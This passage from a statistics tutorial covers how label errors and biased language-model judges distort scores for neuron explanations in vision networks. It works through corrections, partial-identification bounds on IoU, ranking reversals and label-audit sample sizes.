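where ρ is the correlation between the cheap labels and the truth. For labels with 13% error and a concept in 1% of images, ρ² is only 0.05, so 500 checked images are worth 523. A labeler that finds 95% of crosswalks and falsely marks 0.1% of other images has a ρ² of 0.86, and the same 500 checks are worth about 2,700.

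*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes the checked sample as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing. For a concept in 1% of images, a labeler with 95% sensitivity reaches a ρ² of 0.4 only if it falsely marks no more than about 1.3% of the other images.

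Arawjo also recommends checking at least 30 answers per condition, but that is too few for a rare concept. A random sample of 30 images has a 74% chance of containing no crosswalks. In that case, the answers of a labeler that never marks anything would match the person's on every image, and the correction would treat the labeler as perfect. To guard against this, Arawjo suggests adding one imaginary false positive and one imaginary false negative to the checked sample.

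The checked images must be a random sample, and the researcher must not have used them to improve the labeler. For neuron explanations, it makes sense to randomly sample the active and silent images separately, because this also removes errors that depend on the activation. For example, the unit fires on 100 images of fences, and the labeler marks 30 of them as crosswalks. If a person checks 50 of these images and finds no crosswalks, but the labeler had marked 15 of the 50 as crosswalks, the corrected estimate of the crosswalk share is 30% − 15/50 = 0%. A single error rate for the whole dataset would not have revealed the problem.

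A correction measured on one set of images may not be valid for another. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the concept is present in 25% of the checked images but 50% of the test images. The judge marks 45% of the checked images, which is 20 points too many, so prediction-powered inference subtracts 20 points. The judge marks 60% of the test images, so the corrected estimate is 40%, but the true value is 50%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 50%, because it depends on sensitivity and specificity, which are the same for both sets. This helps when prevalence changes, but assuming that a labeler has the same sensitivity for "crosswalk" as for "traffic light" would be risky.

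### When a judge errs differently on two explainers

Researchers often compare explainers, the programs that write the explanations, by having a language model judge whether each explanation is correct. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two explainers, the expected difference between their scores is the true difference in their share of correct explanations, multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. As long as that factor is positive, the better explainer still scores higher, apart from chance. If the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs between the explainers, the worse one can score higher.

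*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) demonstrates this with two versions of a customer-support system, and the same arithmetic applies to explainers. Suppose explainer A explains 65% of features correctly and explainer B explains 63% correctly. The judge accepts 5% of incorrect explanations from either. It accepts 90% of B's correct explanations but only 87% of A's, perhaps because A's style is less familiar to it.

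| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Correct explanations accepted | 0.87 × 65.0 = 56.55% | 0.90 × 63.0 = 56.70% |
| Incorrect explanations accepted | 0.05 × 35.0 = 1.75% | 0.05 × 37.0 = 1.85% |
| Total accepted | 58.30% | 58.55% |

A's true lead of 2 points becomes a deficit of 0.25 points. Judging more features would only make the wrong result more precise. Schultzberg cites work showing that language models favor their own writing, so a comparison is especially doubtful when the judge is the same model as one of the explainers.

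A judge can agree well with people overall and still produce false differences between groups. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups with no real difference, using judges with systematic biases. One judge's agreement with human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". Tests on its raw verdicts still found a significant difference about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. With prediction-powered versions of nine common tests, the false positive rate stayed close to 5% across 2,046 simulated scenarios per test.

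The remedy is to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts for each explainer and correct each score separately. However, detecting a three-point gap in the judge's sensitivity with 80% probability would take nearly 1,800 correct explanations from each explainer. With 200 from each, the margin of error on the gap is about 6 points. If the judge rejects both explainers' wrong explanations at the same rate, this smaller sample is enough to confirm a lead of about 5 points, but not the 2-point lead in the example.

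## Bounding what label errors can hide

Correcting a score for label errors requires a good estimate of the error rates. Often a researcher has only an upper limit, such as "at most 0.5% of the labels are wrong". The researcher can't recover the true score from this limit, but can calculate the lowest and highest values the true score could have.

### The lowest and highest possible IoU

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 images and annotators labeled 100 images "crosswalk". Sixty images are in both groups, so 40 are active only, 40 are labeled only, and the IoU is 60/140 = 0.43. Correcting one wrong label changes the IoU in one of four ways:

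- Removing a false label from an active image lowers the overlap by one.
- Adding a missing label to an active image raises the overlap by one.
- Removing a false label from a silent image shrinks the union by one.
- Adding a missing label to a silent image enlarges the union by one.

A change to the overlap moves the IoU at least as much as a change to the union, so the most damaging errors are the ones on active images. Let I be the overlap, U the union, b the number of active images without a label, and k the largest possible number of wrong labels. Then

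lowest IoU = (I − k)/U, or 0 if k is larger than I

highest IoU = (I + k)/U if k is at most b

highest IoU = (I + b)/(U − (k − b)) if k is larger than b, up to a maximum of 1

With k = 50, the lowest value is 10/140 and the highest is 100/130.

| Labels that may be wrong | Range of the true IoU | Range of the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 0.36 to 0.50 | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| 25 (0.25%) | 0.25 to 0.61 | 98.95% to 99.45% |
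| 50 (0.5%) | 0.07 to 0.77 | 98.7% to 99.7% |
| 80 (0.8%) | 0 to 1 | 98.4% to 100% |

If 0.5% of the labels may be wrong, "crosswalk" could be a nearly useless explanation or a very good one. Wrong labels can change accuracy by at most 0.5 points, because each one counts as one image out of 10,000 instead of one out of 140. But accuracy is of little use here, because a description that never applies scores only 0.2 points below "crosswalk".

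These are worst cases. An IoU of 0.07 would require 50 of the 60 labels on active images to be false, which is unlikely unless the labeler and the neuron make the same mistakes.

### How few labels could reverse a ranking

For two competing explanations, the useful number is the reversal count, which is the smallest number of label changes that would put the second explanation ahead of the first. For IoU, it is the smallest whole number above

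(first IoU − second IoU) × the smaller of the two unions

provided there are enough active images whose labels could change. The smaller union matters because each change there has the larger effect.

The crosswalk neuron from earlier sections had an IoU of 80/120 with "crosswalk" and 78/152 with "traffic light". The formula gives 18.4, so the reversal count is 19. The earlier example, in which annotators missed 19 crosswalks on active images, reverses the ranking with the fewest label changes possible. No set of 18 changes to either concept's labels would be enough. The reversal count is 54 for "crosswalk" and "street" and 45 for "traffic light" and "street".

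If up to 50 labels may be wrong across all three concepts, "crosswalk" could rank first or second, "street" second or third, and "traffic light" anywhere. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting such sets of possible ranks instead of a single order when language models judge AI agents. A reader would then know that either "crosswalk" or "traffic light" could be the best explanation, but "street" could not.

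### Reporting every value the data allow

Economists call this approach partial identification. The researcher reports every value consistent with the data and with the assumptions that seem credible, instead of adding assumptions until the data give a single answer. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) traces bounds for measurement error back to work by Frisch in 1934.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived the bounds for data in which at most a share λ of the records are wrong. They distinguish two kinds of error. In corrupted data, errors can fall anywhere, and the true share lies between

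observed share − λ and observed share + λ

In contaminated data, whether a record is wrong does not depend on its true value, and the range is narrower:

(observed share − λ)/(1 − λ) to observed share/(1 − λ)

For the neuron above, 60 of the 100 active images have the label, so the measured P(concept | active) is 0.60. If at most 5% of the labels on active images are wrong, the true share is between 0.55 and 0.65 for corrupted data and between 0.58 and 0.63 for contaminated data. A software fault that scrambles labels at random would contaminate the data, but annotators who overlook crosswalks corrupt it, because they can make that mistake only where there is a crosswalk. The wider range is therefore usually the right one for concept labels.

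Contamination also differs from independent label error as defined earlier. An annotator who misses one crosswalk in five, whether or not the neuron fires, makes independent errors but does not produce contaminated data.

The bounds depend heavily on which images the ceiling covers. If the researcher knows only that 50 of the 10,000 labels may be wrong, all 50 could be on active images, and P(concept | active) could be anything from 0.10 to 1. *Identification and Estimation with Contaminated Data* makes the related point that extra variables narrow the bounds only if the researcher knows something about how errors are spread over them. Here, the researcher can narrow the bounds by measuring the error rate among active images, since recording which images are active doesn't help by itself.

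Horowitz and Manski also define a breakdown point, the error share at which a bound reaches the end of the scale and stops being informative. For a simple proportion *p*, the breakdown point is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is 40% for P(concept | active) in the example. Applying the same idea to IoU gives a far lower breakdown point, since 60 wrong labels, or 0.6% of the dataset, are enough to bring the lower bound to zero.

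Robust statistics usually aims for estimates that bad data cannot change much. One objection is that, once the data have been collected, it is more natural to estimate bounds on the true value. Bounds suit neuron explanations well, because a score that label errors cannot change also fails to detect wrong explanations.

A researcher may know more about the types of label error than about the total error rate. *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) relates the observed shares to the true ones through a table of misclassification probabilities. For yes-or-no labels, the table holds the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements, and any limit on these numbers restricts the possible values of the true share. If annotators add no false labels and miss at most 20% of crosswalks, then a labeled share of 1% means the true share is between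 1% and 1.25%.

### What assuming independence adds

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. The new test corresponds to the neuron, the reference test to the concept label, and the disease to the concept. According to *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026), regulators still routinely accept performance measured against the reference test as if it were true performance.

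*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the narrowest possible bounds for this case. In one example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and a new test agrees with it on 90% of people. The new test's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the two tests' errors are independent, it is exactly 100%, because a perfect test would agree with this reference 90% of the time. But if the new test tends to repeat the reference's errors, the range is 80% to 90%, which excludes the value obtained by assuming independence.

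The same thing can happen with a neuron. Suppose annotators added no false labels but missed one crosswalk in five, labeling 100 of 125. The effect of these errors depends on how many of the 25 missed crosswalks are in images that activate the neuron.

| Assumption about the 25 missed crosswalks | Number on active images | P(active \| concept) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 25 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
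| Errors are independent of activation | 15 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| The neuron misses most of what annotators miss | 0 to 12 | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.47 |

With the original labels, P(active | concept) is 0.60. This value is correct under independence but too high under the last assumption. That assumption is quite plausible if worn crosswalks are hard for both people and networks to detect.

Obradović found this pattern in a rapid COVID-19 test, which had a false negative rate of 15.4% when measured against a laboratory test. If the laboratory test had 90% sensitivity and no false positives, the true rate was between 20% and 23.9%. A swab that picks up no virus produces a false negative on both tests, so the comparison missed many of the rapid test's failures.

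Assuming that errors are independent also helps when the researcher knows only the maximum number of wrong labels. In the first example, with at most 50 wrong labels, the assumption narrows the possible IoU from 0.07–0.77 to 0.43–0.70 (ignoring chance variation). The lower part of the range disappears because, for a neuron and a concept this rare, independent errors can only lower the measured IoU of a real match. The assumption therefore favors the explanation, so readers have reason to ask for evidence that it holds.

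### Two imperfect sources of labels

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed when a second set of labels can be used to estimate the error rates of the first without any correct labels. Two tests on one population give three independent proportions, which is too few to determine the five unknowns: the prevalence and each test's sensitivity and specificity. A second population with a different prevalence adds three proportions but only one unknown, its prevalence, so six proportions determine six unknowns.

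They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3%.

For crosswalks, the two sources could be crowd workers and a vision-language model, and the two populations could be street scenes and indoor photographs. The method then depends on two assumptions:

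- The two sources make independent errors once the true content of the image is fixed.
- Each source has the same error rates in both populations.

Both assumptions are doubtful. A vision-language model will probably mistake more things for crosswalks on streets than in kitchens, which would violate the second. Even the skin tests may not satisfy the first. Obradović cites later work arguing that the two tests share errors because they rely on the same immune reaction. Shared errors make two sources agree more, so both look more accurate than they are.

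Unless two sources make errors independently, comparing them gives only a minimum amount of error. If they disagree on 60 images, at least one source is wrong on each, so one of them has at least 30 errors. They could share any number of mistakes on the images where they agree. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for panels of language models. Outside validation has to supply limits on sensitivity and specificity, which then limit the possible values of the true share.

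### Judges with bounded error rates

Such limits are fairly easy to use. Suppose a language model accepts 60% of a unit's activating passages as examples of the concept, and a human check puts its sensitivity between 85% and 95% and its specificity between 80% and 90%. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction at the extremes gives

lowest true share = (0.60 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.53

highest true share = (0.60 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.67

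The calculation also works in reverse. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a threshold α for the true rate into a threshold for the judge's verdicts:

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × α

The paper uses estimated error rates. With the least favorable rates in the example, the judge must accept at least 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 57.5% of the passages for the true share to be at least 0.5. The judge accepted 60% of the unit's passages, which meets this threshold, but the calculation doesn't account for sampling error in the 60%.

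In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many from a judge and find the failure rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that best fit both sets. They restrict the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate to 75% credible intervals computed from the human labels, which prevents implausible values when those labels are few. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that treat all cases alike. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

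The result is a single estimate, not a worst case. A 75% interval will miss the true rate fairly often, and when it does, the estimate is biased. Shen and colleagues accept this bias to reduce random variation, which makes sense for estimating an average but not for ruling out a bad explanation.

Limits measured on one set of explanations may also fail to hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* notes that a judge's error rates can depend on its input, so rates measured on one agent do not generally apply to another. It recommends correcting a score only where the checked examples cover the new case, and reporting a range otherwise. The proposed protocol still needs to be tested with live judges.

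### Sampling bounds take the labels as correct

Yan and colleagues derived a sampling margin for IoU, √(ln(2|C|/δ)/2m), that assumes the labels are correct. Here |C| is the number of candidates and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The same formula applies to other scores with a different m. (Their table defines some values of m as shares of the dataset, but m must be a count, as it is in their appendix.) The table gives 95% margins for the neuron with an IoU of 0.43.

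| Score | What m counts | m | Margin, one explanation | Margin, 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All images | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| IoU | Active or labeled images | 140 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| P(concept \| active) | Active images | 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| P(active \| concept) | Labeled images | 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| AUC, inputs ranked by activation | All images × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) | 99 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

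The last two scores are hardest to estimate for rare concepts. If only 10 of the 10,000 images have the label, both margins rise to 0.43 for a single explanation. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept with a prevalence of 0.1% and a neuron that fires on 5% of images. AUC and P(active | concept) had much larger errors than IoU and P(concept | active), whose estimates can also use the many active images.

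The AUC margin may be too pessimistic for some neurons. On real ImageNet data, AUC stabilized faster for output neurons than in simulations, perhaps because those neurons separate their classes well.

Accuracy had the smallest sampling error throughout, but for rare concepts this is because almost nothing moves it. It does have one advantage, which is that label errors are easy to include. If at most a share ε of each candidate's labels are wrong, the true accuracy differs from the accuracy against the labels by at most ε. The total margin is therefore r + ε, where r is the sampling margin, and the guarantee for the chosen explanation ĉ becomes

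true accuracy of ĉ ≥ true accuracy of the best candidate − 2(r + ε)

With 1,000 candidates, r is 0.023. If ε is 0.005, the chosen explanation could be up to 5.6 points less accurate than the best one. Adding images reduces r but not ε, and beyond about 212,000 images ε is larger than r. The guarantee is also nearly useless for a rare concept, because "crosswalk" and a description that never applies differ in accuracy by only 0.2 points.

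From the start, label errors can affect IoU more than sampling does. Fifty wrong labels could lower the score by 0.36, while the sampling margin with 1,000 candidates is 0.19.

### The bootstrap set of candidate concepts

Yan and colleagues also use their resampling test to report several concepts when the choice is unstable. They add concepts, starting with the one chosen most often, until the set accounts for a given number of runs, such as 95 out of 100. This adds only about 30% to the running time of CLIP-Dissect, because the network processes each image just once.

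The size of the sets varies a lot between networks. To cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection needed an average of 2.1 concepts per neuron in ResNet-50, 1.3 in a vision transformer and 7.0 in ConvNeXt. CLIP-Dissect needed 3.1, 5.9 and 5.6 for the same networks.

Even a small set can contain only the wrong concept, because resampling keeps the wrong labels. In the earlier example, where annotators missed half of the crosswalks but no traffic lights, the IoU is 0.36 for "crosswalk" and 0.51 for "traffic light". The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.055 across resamples, so "traffic light" scores higher than "crosswalk" in more than 99% of them. If these are the two leading candidates, the 95% set contains only "traffic light".

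The method comes with a theorem about the probability that the set S contains the desired concept c*, assuming that c* is among the candidates and outscores every other one by a fixed amount. Wrong labels can already break that assumption. The theorem gives

P(c* is in S) ≥ the sum of C(K, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to K − k(S) − 1

Here K is the number of runs, k(S) is the number of runs won by concepts in S, p is the probability that a single run picks the wrong concept, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of K.

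This formula cannot be right, because the guarantee gets weaker as the set grows. With 100 runs and p = 0.05, a set that accounts for 95 runs gets a guarantee of 44%, and a set containing every concept that ever won gets 0%. The set misses c* only if c* won at most K − k(S) runs, so for independent runs the sum should go up to k(S) − 1. The version in the appendix also swaps p and 1 − p.

Even with the sum corrected, the guarantee fails because the runs are not independent. They all resample the same images, so a misleading dataset misleads nearly all of them. Suppose 20% of possible probing datasets lead almost every run to the wrong concept, and the other 80% lead almost every run to the right one. The bootstrap set then misses the right concept about 20% of the time, however many runs there are. For 100 independent runs with the same 20% error rate, the formula gives a chance of practically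 zero. The bootstrap set is best treated as a description of how close the candidate concepts' scores were, with no guaranteed probability of containing the right concept.

### How many labels to audit

People can narrow the range by checking some of the labels. Checking random labels from the whole dataset is inefficient. Even about 3,000 checks with no errors would show, with 95% confidence, only that at most 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and the IoU in the first example could still be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.50.

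It is much cheaper to check every image that is active or labeled, because there are few of them and their labels have the most influence. The only errors left are then missed concepts on images that are both silent and unlabeled. These make an explanation look better than it is, since every missed crosswalk there is one the neuron failed to detect. A researcher can limit them as follows:

1. Choose the lowest acceptable IoU, T, and the risk of accepting an explanation that falls below it. Here T is 0.5 and the risk is 5%.
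2. Check all active images and all labeled silent images. Suppose reviewers check the 140 images in the example and find crosswalks on 85 of the 100 active images and on 30 of the 40 labeled silent ones. The IoU is now 85/130 = 0.65 if no other crosswalks are missing.
3. Work out how many missed crosswalks the explanation can afford, which is M = overlap/T − union. Here M = 85/0.5 − 130 = 40. If M is negative, the explanation has already failed.
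4. Draw a random sample from the R remaining images, here 9,860, and check it. The sample size is n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − (M + 1)/R), rounded up, which gives 719.
5. Accept the explanation only if the sample contains no crosswalks.

If there are 41 or more missed crosswalks, the true IoU is below 0.5, and the sample has at least a 95% chance of including one of them. Being certain to include one would require checking 9,820 of the 9,860 images.

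The rule in step 5 also rejects many good explanations. If 10 crosswalks are missing, the true IoU is 85/140 = 0.61, but the explanation passes only about half the time. Using a larger sample and allowing one or two crosswalks in it keeps the same 5% risk and rejects fewer good explanations. The researcher has to choose the number allowed before seeing the results.

| Crosswalks allowed in the sample | Images to check | Chance of passing if the true IoU is 0.61 |
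|---|---|---|
| 0 | 719 | 48% |
| 1 | 1,139 | 68% |
| 2 | 1,512 | 80% |

These sizes assume that reviewers recognize every crosswalk. If they miss half of the crosswalks in the sample, the number of images needed roughly doubles. Testing several explanations also requires a larger sample, because each test is another chance to accept a wrong explanation. With 20 candidates, the risk for each should be 0.25%, which raises the sample size in the first row from 719 to 1,438 images per candidate.

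The threshold affects the required sample size most when it is close to the measured score. Raising T from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the number of omissions allowed from 40 to 11 and increases the sample from 719 to 2,460. The audit covers only the 10,000 images in the dataset. To claim an IoU of at least 0.5 for images in general, the researcher would have to raise the threshold by the sampling margin, which is about 0.12 here for a single explanation.
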